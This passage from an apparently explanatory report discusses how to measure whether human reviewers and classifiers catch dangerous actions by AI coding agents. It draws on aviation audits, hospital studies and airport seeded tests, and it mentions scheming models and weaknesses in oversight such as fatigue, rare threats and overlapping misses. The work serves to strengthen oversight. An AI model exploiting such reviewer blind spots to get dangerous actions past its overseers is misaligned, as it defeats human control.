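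With a better reviewer, overlap could matter far more. Suppose a company has tested its reviewer properly and found that they catch 90 of 100 dangerous actions, while the classifier misses 11 of the same 100. The number that get past both could be anywhere from 0, if the classifier catches all 10 that the reviewer misses, to 10, if it misses them all too. The figure of 1.1 is based on the assumption that the two sets of misses are unrelated, which a measured catch rate of 90 per cent does not justify. The company would need to measure how often the reviewer catches the actions that the classifier lets through.

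Overlap can arise even when neither layer influences the other. The testers were not reviewing the classifier's decisions, so the overlap most likely arose because some dangerous commands were harder to recognise than others. Running the layers in sequence could increase or reduce the overlap, since a reviewer may be less careful after the classifier's check but would also have fewer prompts to read.

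This is one reason the example illustrates a method and does not predict what would happen in a real deployment. The testers also had nothing of their own at risk, and the figure of 100 dangerous actions is arbitrary, since the experiment was not designed to measure how often an agent attempts one. Even the classifier's miss rate depends on the test. Apollo Research, an AI safety start-up, tested it with synthetic attacks, and its miss rate fell from 12 to 7 per cent after Anthropic strengthened it. Anthropic warns against treating the 7 per cent as the rate in real use.

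### Changes after approval

A safety case that is accurate when signed can be wrong a few months later. Even within a session, the catch rate among Anthropic's testers fell from about 17 per cent to about 5 per cent. If a reviewer's catch rate started at 90 per cent and fell in the same proportion, it would drop to about 26 per cent, and the number of dangerous actions that get past both layers would rise from 1.1 to about 8 per 100. Nobody has shown that a good reviewer would decline like this, but a catch rate measured in the first half hour cannot represent the whole day.

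*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* also describes a slower drift. A team starts by using AI for low-risk jobs such as documentation and tests. The results are good, so the team gives it harder work and checks less of it. Eventually the AI system writes most of the new software, and the staff no longer understand the code well enough to notice that something is wrong. This can happen without any scheming by the model. The reviewers consider it highly plausible without strong controls, though they base that judgement on experience in other industries, not on observations at Google.

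RobotCorp's safety case deals with one source of change. Its value for *E* applies only to a particular combination of model version, surrounding software and permissions. If any of these changes, the agent can propose code but cannot add it to the product until RobotCorp has repeated the tests.

But all three conditions concern the agent. If RobotCorp halved the number of reviewers or doubled their workload, the conditions would not change and the agent would keep its permissions. When Uber reduced the number of employees in each test car from two to one, it could have left the car's software unchanged. A safety case that depends on people therefore also needs conditions about them, such as a maximum number of changes per reviewer per day. Even with such a limit, somebody would have to measure the catch rate again to find out whether experienced reviewers had begun to skim.

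### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air. It exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had leaked onto a hot pipe in a part of the aircraft that the crew could not reach and that had no automatic fire suppression. About a year earlier, a safety case had described the Nimrod as safe.

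*The Nimrod Review* (2009), the official inquiry led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, examined the loss of RAF Nimrod XV230. It found that the people preparing the safety case widely assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so the work became a paperwork exercise. The inquiry concluded that a competent safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss. These conclusions appear in *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, an article by the aviation safety consultancy Aerossurance.

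*Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) describes how the Nimrod safety case was produced. The military outsourced it entirely to the aircraft's original manufacturers. Nobody at RAF Kinloss, the Nimrods' home base, helped prepare it, and very few people there knew it existed. Forty per cent of the risks it identified had not been properly dealt with, including the one that destroyed the aircraft. Officials nevertheless accepted it as complete during a slide presentation.

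Audits of military safety cases tended to examine how people had produced the documents, not whether their contents were true. Haddon-Cave called the result "paper safety". An expert witness at an earlier inquiry, into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash, had made the same complaint about auditors who followed paper trails without checking what was happening in practice. An AI safety case could repeat this mistake by citing a review policy, training records and complete logs as evidence that reviewers catch dangerous actions.

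The comparison is limited because the Nimrod's fatal fault involved pipes and fuel, and no reviewer was supposed to spot it in flight. The comparison does apply to how the safety case was produced, by people who did not operate or maintain the aircraft and who expected to find it safe. The Nimrod's long record of successful flights also resembles an AI agent's long run of harmless actions, which is weak evidence that its overseers would catch a dangerous one.

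One notorious failure is also weak evidence about safety cases in general. In *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, a response to criticism by Nancy Leveson, Wilkinson objects that the Nimrod gets much more attention than the benefits other researchers have reported, but accepts that there is little rigorous evidence on how well safety cases work. Haddon-Cave also wanted to keep safety cases, and described them as invaluable when people use them properly.

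His inquiry recommended calling safety cases "risk cases", so that their authors would concentrate on managing risk instead of assuming safety. It also recommended giving front-line operators and maintainers a major role in writing them. A senior RAF commander had already said that any review of the Nimrod case must involve air and ground crews, so that its authors would understand current practices. For an AI system, this would mean involving the people who answer the prompts or read the flagged cases. They could report that the queue is too long or that the screen leaves out information they need, but they may not know how many dangerous actions they miss.

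## How can an oversight job be observed before the system is deployed?

Haddon-Cave wanted front-line staff to help write safety cases. A company about to deploy a new AI system may have no such staff, because nobody has overseen the system yet. It still has to decide how many reviewers to hire and what to show them, and those decisions are easiest to change before deployment.

Researchers who study people and technology at work call this the envisioned world problem. Woods and Dekker (2000), in *Anticipating the effects of technological change*, asked how studies of present work can guide a design when the new technology will change the work, including what expertise means and how things go wrong. Miller and Feigh (2019), in *Addressing the envisioned world problem*, list four difficulties from this earlier work. People picture the future job differently, every picture is vague about much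 of it, and a picture can contradict research findings on the effects of such changes. Supporters of the change are also too confident that it will have exactly the effects they predict.

Suppose a plan says that an engineer will review every change a coding agent makes. The security team may picture a line-by-line audit, while the product manager may picture a quick look. Neither may have considered that 40 changes could be waiting at five o'clock. To see what the job would involve before deployment, the company can study the most similar existing job, simulate the future job, or try it on a small scale.

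### Starting from a job that exists

Miller and Feigh recommend working out what the future job will demand before building the technology for it. They expect most of the constraints on the present job to remain, and some new ones can be predicted. For example, a message between Earth and Mars takes at least four minutes each way, so support staff on Earth won't be able to answer an astronaut's question immediately, whatever software they have. When designers start with the technology, users may reject it or work around it, as happened with electronic flight strips in air traffic control. These examples make the argument plausible but don't show how often each approach succeeds.

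Researchers who want to build a robot assistant first studied how human assistants do the job at a hospital in Munich. For *Unwritten rules of healthcare assistance for robotic systems* (Stabenow, Jurosch and colleagues, 2026), they watched assistants help with 28 changes of wound dressings. They scanned each item used and pressed a key whenever something relevant happened, such as a request or a wait. Their first set of keys recorded who was talking, which was useless because the patient and the person treating the wound talked almost constantly. The researchers revised the keys over four rounds.

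Many handovers took place without speech. The assistant usually stood ready with the material for a moment before the other person took it. A designer who had assumed that the assistant waits for spoken instructions would have built a robot unsuited to the work.

For a team that will review an agent's code, the nearest existing job is reviewing colleagues' code. Observing that job can show how long a review takes, what interrupts it and what happens to someone who refuses a change just before a release. Seeing how reviewers treat an agent that produces ten times as much code as a colleague requires a small pilot with the real agent. However, the first users are often volunteers who like the technology, and they may take more care while it is new. The agent also acts during a pilot, so other safeguards are needed in case the review does not work as planned.

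### Finding what the procedure assumes

An observer needs visible signs of whether a rule's assumptions hold. The rule "A second engineer independently checks any change to the payment code" assumes that a second engineer is free, that somebody recognises which changes affect payments, and that the second engineer has not heard the first one's opinion. The observer can check these assumptions by recording how long the change waited, whether anyone labelled it as a payment change, and whether the first engineer's verdict was on the screen when the second engineer opened it. If designers cannot say what an observer would see if an assumption were false, they should rewrite the assumption.

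*Smart pumps and random safety audits in a Neonatal Intensive Care Unit* describes a unit that prepared for spot checks in a similar way. Its doctors and nurses agreed on 23 devices and procedures where staff often seemed not to follow the recommendations, then made a card for each that listed what an auditor should check. For work shared with an AI system, *AI Agents and Human Performance*, a blog post by the consultancy Human Reliability, suggests writing down every step and who does it: the AI system alerts the operator, the operator reviews its recommendation and confirms or overrides it, the system acts, and the operator monitors the result. Each step a person performs involves assumptions to check.

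This takes hours rather than weeks, but it finds only the assumptions that somebody thinks to question. The Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) makes the search more systematic. An analyst lists the activities in a procedure and describes six aspects of each:

- its input, which starts the activity or is what it changes;
- its output;
- its preconditions;
- the resources it needs;
- whatever controls it, such as a rule or a supervisor;
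- its time limits.

The analyst then links activities where the output of one is a precondition of another, and looks for gaps. An output may be pointless if no other activity uses it, and a precondition that no activity produces may never be met. The analyst asks the people who will do the work about these gaps, for example what they will do if a resource is missing.

Clay-Williams, Hounsgaard and Hollnagel (2015), in *Where the rubber meets the road*, tried this on two draft hospital procedures that looked ready to use. One was a Danish procedure for moving patients from intensive care to an ordinary ward. Staff from both units spent an hour and a half building the model, which had nine activities. The procedure's main purpose was to make patients and relatives feel secure about the move, but none of the nine activities served that purpose. Several activities also depended on a doctor and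 a nurse from each unit meeting at short notice, which the staff decided was unrealistic.

The other draft, from Australia, set out what an intensive care unit should do as it filled up. A researcher found 22 activities in it. Many produced outputs that nothing else used, and staff could not have completed some by following the text exactly. The draft also left out releasing spare beds for planned operations when the unit had room.

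The method can therefore find faults that a careful reader misses, though two cases without a comparison group cannot show that the revised procedures led to fewer workarounds. The Danish staff were also describing how they imagined future transfers, so their account was still work-as-imagined, though better informed than a manager's. An analyst can instead build the model from notes of observed work, which takes longer. *Using Functional Resonance Analysis Methodology to identify potential safety improvements*, a study in a veterinary hospital, describes the method as demanding and partly subjective. Analysts can spend time debating whether something is a precondition or a resource without improving the procedure.

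Applying the method to code review would mean asking who uses a reviewer's reasons for rejecting a change. If nobody does, the agent may submit another change with the same fault the next day.

### Watching people and asking them

In shadowing, an observer follows a reviewer through an ordinary shift and notes what they do, in what order and for how long. In a contextual interview, the observer also asks about things that have just happened, such as why the reviewer opened one file and not another. Both methods reveal habits that people would not think to mention in a meeting, but they take many hours per person. A question such as "Did you look at the tests?" may also prompt the reviewer to look at them next time. Saving the questions for a break loses some detail but disturbs the work less.

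Shadowing shows little of what people are thinking. A reviewer who looks at a screen for three minutes may be tracing an error or thinking about something unrelated. Cognitive task analysis is a set of methods for finding out what skilled people notice, know and decide. A common one is the critical decision method, in which the interviewer asks the person to recount a recent difficult case from beginning to end. The interviewer then returns to each decision and asks what the person had noticed, what else they considered and what a beginner might have missed.

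In *Understanding complex clinical reasoning in infectious diseases for improving clinical decision support*, ten specialists each described a recent case that was hard to diagnose or treat. Researchers learn little about ordinary days from difficult cases, so *Designing for implementation*, a study of hospital trauma care, combined accounts of such cases with interviews that broke routine work into steps. Researchers can also write a scenario based on earlier observations and ask people to talk through it, as *Exploring everyday work as a dynamic non-event and adaptations to manage safety* did with anaesthesia.

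The time and number of people needed to study an oversight job vary widely. *Joint EAES-SAGES framework for developing procedure-specific surgical quality assessment tools* allows three to six months for the analysis, typically with more than 15 experts. Ten interviews about code review could take two weeks.

Most of this research relies on what people say. In *The use of cognitive task analysis in clinical and health services research*, a systematic review, interviews were a data source 73 times and observation only 27 times. That is a serious weakness for studying oversight, because reviewers can't describe faults they never noticed. Interviews are better at showing what information a good reviewer uses, so that designers can make sure the new screen includes it.

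### Trying out the future job

The simplest trial is a walk-through. The designers give future reviewers a mock-up of the screen and a specific case, and ask them to say at each step what they would do and what they would need to know. This takes an afternoon and exposes missing information and unclear responsibilities. But people talking through a single case have no other cases waiting, so they will usually describe a careful review.

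In *To Intervene or not to Intervene* (1999), Dekker and Woods used a more demanding version to study a plan for air traffic control. Pilots would choose their own routes and keep their own distance from other aircraft, and controllers would step in only when something went wrong. No such system existed, so the researchers worked with controllers, pilots and other experts to write "future incidents", which are plausible failures of the planned system. These experts did not take part in the later tests.

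In one test, four working air traffic controllers, a pilot and a flight dispatcher studied the future rules from invented handbook pages. The researchers showed them a radar picture and explained it as a controller would at a change of shift. In the scenario, one aircraft then lost its radio and stopped reporting its altitude just after it began to climb. The participants had to solve the problem together under the future rules, while a camera recorded what they said and marked on the picture.

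One controller wanted to take control of all the incoming aircraft, but others said this would be a mad scramble. Asking every pilot to announce each move would have flooded the controllers with messages. Taking control of only the nearest aircraft might have put those aircraft in the path of others. The controllers could not issue a useful warning either, because nobody knew where the silent aircraft was going. Eventually, one controller asked whether they had to do anything.

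The designers had assumed that a controller would wait for enough evidence and then step in. The test suggested that by then the controller might be able to do little, but that stepping in earlier would be hard to justify and would affect too many aircraft. An alarm would not remove the dilemma, because somebody would have to decide how early it should go off. Someone who supervises an AI agent by stepping in only when something seems wrong could face the same choice.

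Dekker and Woods argue that such a test is valid if the problems resemble those of the future job and the participants have real expertise, even if the equipment is crude. That seems right for finding out whether a job is possible. But their participants had a still picture and no time limit, so the test could not show how well people would do the job under pressure or whether they would still pay attention after a quiet month.

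A simulation in the real workplace comes closer to actual working conditions. Future reviewers work through a prepared queue in the actual software, at their own desks, with the usual messages and meetings. *Bringing usability testing to the front lines* explains that US guidance on medical devices calls for something similar, with representative users performing realistic tasks in the setting where they will use the device. This can reveal that an alert is hidden behind another window or that colleagues interrupt every few minutes. However, a simulation rarely lasts longer than a few hours because it takes people away from their work, and the reviewers know that it is a test.

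In a parallel run, which engineers often call shadow mode, the AI system works on real tasks for weeks, but its output does not take effect. A coding agent could work on a copy of the company's code while engineers keep working as usual. Reviewers approve or refuse the agent's changes as if their decisions would take effect. They face the real volume of work and the monotony of reviewing mostly harmless changes, which no short simulation can reproduce.

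When the agent works on a copy of the code, the company pays for much of the work twice. The reviewers also know that a mistake will do no harm, as Anthropic's testers may have assumed when they approved dangerous commands. And the copy gradually stops resembling the real code, because if a change the agent makes on Monday never reaches the product, its work on Tuesday may build on something the product doesn't have.

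### How airlines observe ordinary flights

Trials like these need a way to record what people do that does not depend on one observer's impressions. The line operations safety audit, the source of Klinect's figures on departures from procedure, is a good model. It began in 1994, when Delta Air Lines wanted to know whether pilots used their teamwork training on ordinary flights. Klinect, Murray and colleagues, in *Line Operation Safety Audits (LOSA)*, set out the ten characteristics that they consider essential:

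1. Observers sit in the cockpit on regular scheduled flights, never on training or test flights.
2. They record no names, flight numbers or dates.
3. A crew may refuse, and the observer then takes another flight without asking why.
4. Management and the pilots' association sponsor the audit together.
5. The observation form concentrates on safety, usually on the threats and errors in each flight and how the crew managed them.
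6. The observers have training, and pilots trust them.
7. The records go to a place that pilots trust, such as an outside organisation.
8. A group of airline staff checks the records for mistakes before anyone analyses them.
9. The audit produces specific targets for improvement.
10. The airline tells its pilots the results and what it plans to change.

Most of these protect the pilots, because pilots who fear punishment will follow procedures strictly while someone is watching. The US Federal Aviation Administration's guide *Line Operations Safety Audits* (2006) calls this "angel" performance. Airlines' existing check flights, in which an examiner assesses the crew, rarely revealed the shortcuts that pilots take on other days. The company that Klinect and colleagues set up to run the audits therefore won't work for an airline until management and pilots have signed an agreement not to use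 the observations for discipline. After more than 2,200 observed flights, the developers knew of no pilot who had been disciplined because of an observation.

Human Reliability gives an example of a practice that people may hide from their managers. Researchers found that intensive care nurses sometimes gave an urgent medicine without a prescription when no doctor was available. The researchers thought of a system that would let the nurse record this and alert a doctor to authorise it. The nurses said it could never be built, because managers who learned of the practice would "double down and exclude it". An automated prescribing system designed without this knowledge might have blocked urgent treatment. This is one consultant's anecdote, but a reviewer who skims an agent's changes has a similar reason not to tell managers.

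Most observers are pilots from the airline. Management and the pilots' association can each draw up a list of candidates and choose those who appear on both. A few observers come from outside because they notice things insiders have stopped seeing. Training typically takes five days: two in a classroom, two on trial flights and one to compare results and correct misunderstandings. The FAA recommends discarding an observer's account of a trial flight if it lacks detail and the observer cannot fill the gaps from memory.

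During the flight, observers make only brief notes and speak up only if they see serious and immediate danger. Afterwards, they fill in the form and write an account of the whole flight. If the crew asks how it performed, observers politely decline to answer.

An analyst checks the codes on the form against the written account and corrects any that do not match. Then a group of people who know the airline's procedures compares the recorded errors with the manuals. If an observer has recorded a missed callout that no manual requires, the group deletes the error. This review also makes it harder for managers to dismiss unwelcome results.

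The FAA recommends at least 50 observations for each type of aircraft and 10 to 15 per observer. Writing up one flight often takes three or four hours, so an audit of 150 flights can take 450 to 600 hours just to write up. The whole process takes 6 to 12 months.

The guide offers a rule of thumb for interpreting the results. If 5 per cent of crews make a certain error, the problem may lie with those crews, but if 50 per cent make it, the procedure is probably at fault. Half of a workforce can also share a bad habit, so the written accounts are still needed to find out why the crews made the error.

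The guide is less careful about measuring improvement. In its example, an airline finds unstable approaches on 16 per cent of flights, makes changes, finds them on 12 per cent three years later, and concludes that the changes worked. If each audit covered 300 flights, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference would run from a fall of 9.5 percentage points to a rise of 1.5, so chance could explain the improvement.

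According to the FAA's *Line Operations Safety Assessments (LOSA)*, airlines and the regulator have adapted the method for use outside the cockpit, in aircraft maintenance and ground handling, after trials with over 100 workers. AI companies would find some of the ten characteristics harder to provide. Many raters work for contractors who can easily replace them, and have no association to sign an agreement on their behalf. In a team of six reviewers, colleagues may also recognise who gave an anonymous account, so an outside organisation should hold the records and report only on the team as a whole.

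### Do people behave differently under observation?

People probably work differently when they are observed, and no promise of confidentiality can rule this out. Someone who knows that an observer is recording whether they read each change is likely to read more of them. People who volunteer to be observed may also differ from those who refuse. Some people may be nervous enough to perform worse, but extra care is the greater problem for a study of oversight, because it makes the gap between oversight as designed and as practised look smaller than it is.

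People may follow procedures more closely when they are watched, so seeing them depart from procedure is stronger evidence than seeing them comply. Airline observers sat in full view of the crew and still saw intentional departures on about half of flights, so the true rate is unlikely to be much lower. If they had seen none, that would have been weak evidence that crews follow procedures when no one is watching.

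Disguised observation is a partial answer. In the Dutch hospital study of barcode scanning, van der Veen and colleagues planned to introduce each observer as someone monitoring how well the ward's medicine distribution system worked. The observers practised in another hospital and had to score at least 8 out of 10 in a written exam. They then spent a supervised trial week on the wards, and the researchers discarded that week's data. Observers chose medication rounds at random and watched as many different nurses as possible. They had to step in if they saw a potentially serious error, but the error still counted in the results.

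The disguise hid the purpose of the observation, but nurses could still see the observer and may have been more careful than usual. Disguise also conflicts with the openness that the airline audit depends on. If a company misleads its reviewers once, they may not believe its next promise of confidentiality. Openness is usually better when the same small team is observed repeatedly.

If the review tool logs how long each change stays open, the company can also compare the same person's observed and unobserved hours. If a reviewer spends a median of six minutes on a change with an observer present and two minutes otherwise, the observer's notes describe how that person works when watched. The logs need the same protection as the notes, or reviewers will learn to leave changes open while they do something else.

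### A plan for a team that will review an agent's code

Suppose a company expects a coding agent to produce 240 changes a day. Its procedure requires one of 12 engineers to review each change before it enters the product, and a second engineer to independently check any change that affects security. Each engineer has two hours a day for 20 first reviews, or six minutes per change.

In the first week, observers watch each engineer review colleagues' code for an hour. If changes similar in size to the agent's take 15 minutes to review now, reviewing 20 would take five hours, and the company can reject the plan before the agent has written anything. The engineers then spend half a day working through hypothetical future incidents. In one, a change passes every test but lets more employees read customers' data. In another, the release is due in 20 minutes and a colleague says the change is fine.

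If the company keeps the plan, the agent works on a copy of the code for six weeks. Observers watch each engineer for five one-hour sessions. Most of these take place in the last three weeks, when the novelty has worn off, and at least two take place late in the day. Including the first week, there are 72 sessions, which five observers can cover within the airline limit of 15 each. Four observers come from other engineering teams and one from outside the company, and none of them manages the reviewers. Any engineer may refuse, but if several do, the company should stop and find out why they do not trust the study.

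The company decides in advance which findings would count against the design, because it is easy to excuse a bad result afterwards. The thresholds here are only examples:

| Assumption | What observers record | Finding that counts against the design |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers have enough time | The queue, the minutes per change and the files opened | In over a tenth of sessions, someone approves a change without opening every altered file |
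| Their attention lasts | The same, early and late in the day | Reviewers leave twice as many altered files unopened late in the day |
| They understand the changes | Their explanation, after the session, of two changes they approved | An expert judges over a tenth of the explanations wrong |
| The second check is independent | What the second engineer sees or hears before reading the code | The second engineer already knows the first verdict in over a tenth of checks |
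| Reviewers can refuse | What follows a refusal in the present code reviews | A manager overrides a refusal without answering the objection |

The observers look at refusals in the current code reviews because the parallel run has no deadlines, so refusing a change there has no consequences. If one engineer accounts for most of the unopened files, a conversation may be enough. If nine of the 12 leave files unopened, the company should reduce the number of changes or add reviewers.

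Sixty sessions in the parallel run give only rough percentages. If observers saw a shortcut in half of them, and the sessions were independent, the margin of error would be about 13 percentage points either way. But sessions with the same engineer resemble one another. A set of *n* sessions, with *m* per engineer and a correlation of *ρ* between the same engineer's sessions, contains about as much information as *n*/(1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*) independent sessions. With five sessions per engineer and a correlation of 0.3, the 60 sessions are equivalent to about 27 independent ones, and the margin grows to 19 points. A sample this size can distinguish a common practice from an unusual one, but a habit that appears in one session in 100 has a better than even chance of never appearing in 60.

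To find out whether reviewers recognise unsafe changes, somebody has to plant faults and record where they are. Observing more sessions would not settle this, because when a reviewer approves a faulty change, the observer may miss the fault too.

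## How can one measure whether overseers catch what they should?

In a seeded test, testers place known bad items in an overseer's normal stream of work and record how many the overseer stops. Anthropic's experiment with dangerous Claude Code commands was a seeded test with one planted item per person. Airports run seeded tests every day, and their records are the best evidence of how to interpret the results.

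### Planting the items

Suppose the company with the coding agent wants to test its 12 engineers, who review 240 changes a day. It first has to decide what they should stop, and its own past incidents are a good place to start. For the *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a pharmacist and a nurse based the planted errors on recurring, thoroughly documented opioid incidents that staff had reported over a year. A panel of five experts approved the scenario. Preparation took about 15 hours of work.

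Incident records contain only faults that somebody noticed, so the company should add others, such as silent defects that pass every automatic check. Two experts should separately confirm that each planted change is bad and that the reviewer's screen shows enough to reveal the problem. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*, a study of airport tests, recommends a large library of items that represent the real threats. It also notes that difficulty depends on an object's angle, what overlaps it and how cluttered the bag is. In code review, difficulty might depend on the size of a change and the number of files it alters.

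The planted changes should arrive at random times, in the same queue and format as the agent's own. If they make up 2 per cent of the total, the team will see about five a day. The engineers should know that the company runs such tests and who will see the results, but not which changes are planted.

A planted item must do no harm, whatever the reviewer decides. The review software should block every planted change from entering the product, and someone should keep a list of them and confirm that each one has been removed. Planted items should not involve real people. A false fraud warning on a real benefit claim, for example, could delay the claimant's payment.

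Afterwards, someone should show reviewers what they missed and explain why it mattered. Immediate feedback helps people learn, but it also reveals which items were tests, so the company might wait until the end of each week. Managers should see only team averages unless the company has told reviewers otherwise.

Every decision has one of four outcomes, which *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* sets out for airport screening. The reviewer can refuse a bad item (a catch), approve a bad item (a miss), refuse a harmless item (a false alarm) or approve a harmless item. A test that ignores false alarms is easy to pass. NASA's *Guidebook for Limited Sample Probability of Detection (LS-POD) Demonstration* (Koshti, Parker and colleagues, 2021), which covers testing inspectors of spacecraft parts, notes that an inspector who calls everything flawed will detect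 100 per cent of the flaws.

Counting false alarms requires items known to be harmless, and nobody has checked most of the agent's ordinary changes closely enough to know. The company can plant harmless changes that experts have checked, or ask experts to re-examine a sample of refusals. It should also record the reason for each refusal, because an engineer who rejects a change over a badly named variable has not caught the security hole in the next line.

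### What airports have learned

Threat image projection (TIP) inserts a stored X-ray image of a weapon or other prohibited item into the images of 1 to 4 per cent of passengers' bags. Screeners press a button when they suspect something, and the system immediately tells them whether the threat was fictional. If it was, they inspect the bag again without it. European Union rules require further training for screeners who score below a threshold, and some airports also reward or penalise screeners for their scores.

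Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*. They first measured reliability, which is how far differences between screeners' scores reflect skill rather than luck, on a scale from 0 (all luck) to 1 (all skill). About 100 tests per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, provided the average catch rate was below 90 per cent. That is enough to compare groups, but Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8 if a score has consequences for an individual.

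More tests improve reliability. If a set of tests has reliability *r*, a set *k* times as large has reliability *kr*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*). Raising reliability from 0.7 to 0.9 therefore takes nearly four times as many tests, or about 390 instead of 100. Screeners averaged 345 tests in half a year.

By the last half-year, reaching a reliability of 0.9 would have taken 728 tests, more than any screener had done. Most screeners were scoring so well that there was little difference left to measure. They may have become more skilled or learned to recognise the images. The airport reported replacing at least a tenth of the images every year, so some could have stayed in use for a long time. The team's average can still be useful when reliability is low. If 12 reviewers are equally good, a test cannot rank them, but it can still measure how many bad items they catch.

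The airport also ran covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners with a TIP score one standard deviation above average had roughly one and a half times the odds of catching these items, so the score gives some indication of who is good at the job. But screeners caught only 79 per cent of the items in the covert tests, a smaller share than in TIP, so a safety case that used the TIP score as the catch rate for real bombs would be too optimistic.

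One reason is that some TIP images look wrong. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated 600 of them and judged that 34 per cent contained a visible flaw or an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65 per cent when the system projected the threat onto loose items in a tray and 8 per cent when it used a bag. Screeners might learn to look for signs of a test instead of signs of a threat. The company can check whether its planted changes have the same problem by asking engineers outside the study to sort them from real ones. If the engineers do better than chance, the planted changes need more work.

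TIP also changes the job it measures. If one of the agent's changes in 1,000 is dangerous and the company plants faults in another 2 per cent, reviewers see about 21 times as many bad changes as they otherwise would. Airports do this deliberately, because people miss more targets when targets are rare. Planting faults may well help reviewers too, but the company can't assume that the catch rate will stay the same once it stops planting them.

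### Ability and willingness to refuse

A reviewer may miss bad items because they look harmless, or because the reviewer is reluctant to refuse anything without strong evidence. Signal detection theory separates these two causes. It assumes that every item gives the reviewer some impression of danger, that bad items give a stronger impression on average, and that the reviewer refuses an item when the impression exceeds a personal threshold. Sensitivity, *d*′, is the distance between the average impressions of bad and harmless items. The criterion, *c*, is the position of the threshold, and a higher value means that the reviewer needs more evidence to refuse.

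If *H* is the catch rate and *F* the false-alarm rate, then *d*′ = Z(*H*) − Z(*F*) and *c* = −½[Z(*H*) + Z(*F*)]. Z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so that 50 per cent becomes 0, 84 per cent about 1 and 16 per cent about −1. Here are three invented reviewers:

| Reviewer | Bad items refused | Harmless items refused | *d*′ | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 84% | 16% | 2.0 | 0.0 |
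| B | 50% | 2.3% | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| C | 84% | 50% | 1.0 | −0.5 |

A and C have the same catch rate, but C achieves it by refusing half of the harmless items. A and B are equally good at telling bad items from harmless ones, and differ only in that B refuses fewer items. If 10 items in 1,000 are bad, B makes the right decision 97 per cent of the time and A only 84 per cent, although B lets through five bad items and A fewer than two.

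The remedies differ too. B might catch more if managers stopped complaining about delays. C needs training or a clearer screen, and pressing C to refuse more would only add false alarms.

The comparison between A and B assumes that impressions of bad items vary as much as impressions of harmless ones. In X-ray screening, impressions of bad items seem to vary about twice as much. When the spreads differ, researchers use a different measure, √(2/(1 + *s*²)) × [Z(*H*) − *s*Z(*F*)], where *s* is the spread for harmless items divided by the spread for bad ones. With *s* at 0.5, A scores 1.9 and B scores 1.3, so A is better. The company can estimate *s* by asking reviewers how confident they are in each decision.

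A single accuracy score can hide a change in how much evidence people need before they say that something is present. In an experiment reported in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026), 290 people judged whether sets of 16 words contained a particular theme. Some worked alone, while others saw a recommendation from an AI system that was right 70 per cent of the time. Accuracy did not differ significantly, but people who saw a recommendation needed less evidence to say that the theme was present, with a criterion (the measure of how much evidence they needed) 0.19 to 0.34 lower than that of people working alone. Another group could explore the evidence with the AI system's help but saw no recommendation, and their criterion did not differ significantly from that of people working alone.

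Benk and Miller counted themes found, not AI errors caught, so their results provide little information about catch rates. They also conclude that experts are as susceptible as novices, but their participants were members of the public who differed in how much they knew about the task. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) applies the same theory to language models that check other models' work. It points out that such an overseer can become more accurate by getting better at telling correct work from incorrect work, or merely by becoming more suspicious.

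### How many planted items are enough?

NASA requires inspectors of critical metal parts in crewed spacecraft to show a detection rate of 90 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. One way to show this is to catch every flaw in a set of at least 29 flawed specimens. If an inspector's true detection rate were exactly 90 per cent, the chance of catching 29 out of 29 would be 0.9²⁹, or 4.7 per cent. With 28 specimens it would be 5.2 per cent, just above the 5 per cent that 95 per cent confidence allows. An inspector who misses one flaw needs 46 specimens in total, and one who misses two needs 61.

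This is a hard test to pass. An inspector with a true catch rate of 95 per cent would catch all 29 only 23 per cent of the time, so failing does not show that an inspector's rate is below 90 per cent. Inspectors should not retake the test until they pass, because one with a rate of exactly 90 per cent has a 21 per cent chance of passing at least once in five attempts.

If a reviewer catches all *n* planted items, the 95 per cent upper bound on the miss rate is about 3/*n*. This bound, *m*, is the miss rate at which a perfect score would have a 5 per cent chance, so (1 − *m*)ⁿ = 0.05, and the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. After a perfect score on 100 items, the miss rate could therefore still be as high as about 3 per cent, and after 300 items, about 1 per cent. In the RobotCorp example, the safety case needed a catch rate above 97.5 per cent, which would take 119 catches in 119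 trials to show.

Measuring false alarms requires a separate sample of harmless items. To show with the same confidence that the false-alarm rate is below 1 per cent, a reviewer would have to approve 299 such items without refusing any.

These calculations treat each trial as an independent sample from the faults that matter. Catching 29 versions of the same fault shows only that a reviewer can recognise that fault. NASA's test likewise applies to one inspector, one method and one size of flaw.

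If 2 per cent of items are planted, each of the company's engineers sees one every two or three working days and would need over three months to see 29. The whole team sees about 144 in a six-week parallel run. If the team catches 80 per cent of them, the margin of error is about 6.5 percentage points, or more once the company accounts for the similarity among each engineer's results. The average can also hide weak reviewers, because a team in which ten engineers catch 90 per cent and two catch 30 per cent still averages 80 per cent.

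### Why a good score may not last

Reviewers who do well in a test may do worse in service, because the conditions differ. The company can vary the most important ones:

| What differs in service | How to vary it in the test |
|---|---|
| Bad items are rarer | Run separate periods with planted items at 5, 2 and 0.5 per cent |
| Shifts are longer | Plant items throughout the shift and record the time since the last break |
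| Workload is higher | Include busy days, or vary the length of the queue |
| Real failures look different | Save whole types of fault for later rounds, and have outsiders design some |

The first is the hardest to test. At a planting rate of 0.5 per cent, the company would plant only about 36 changes in six weeks, and matching a real rate of one in 1,000 would mean planting one every four days. If the catch rate falls as planted items become rarer, a safety case should use a catch rate below the lowest one measured.

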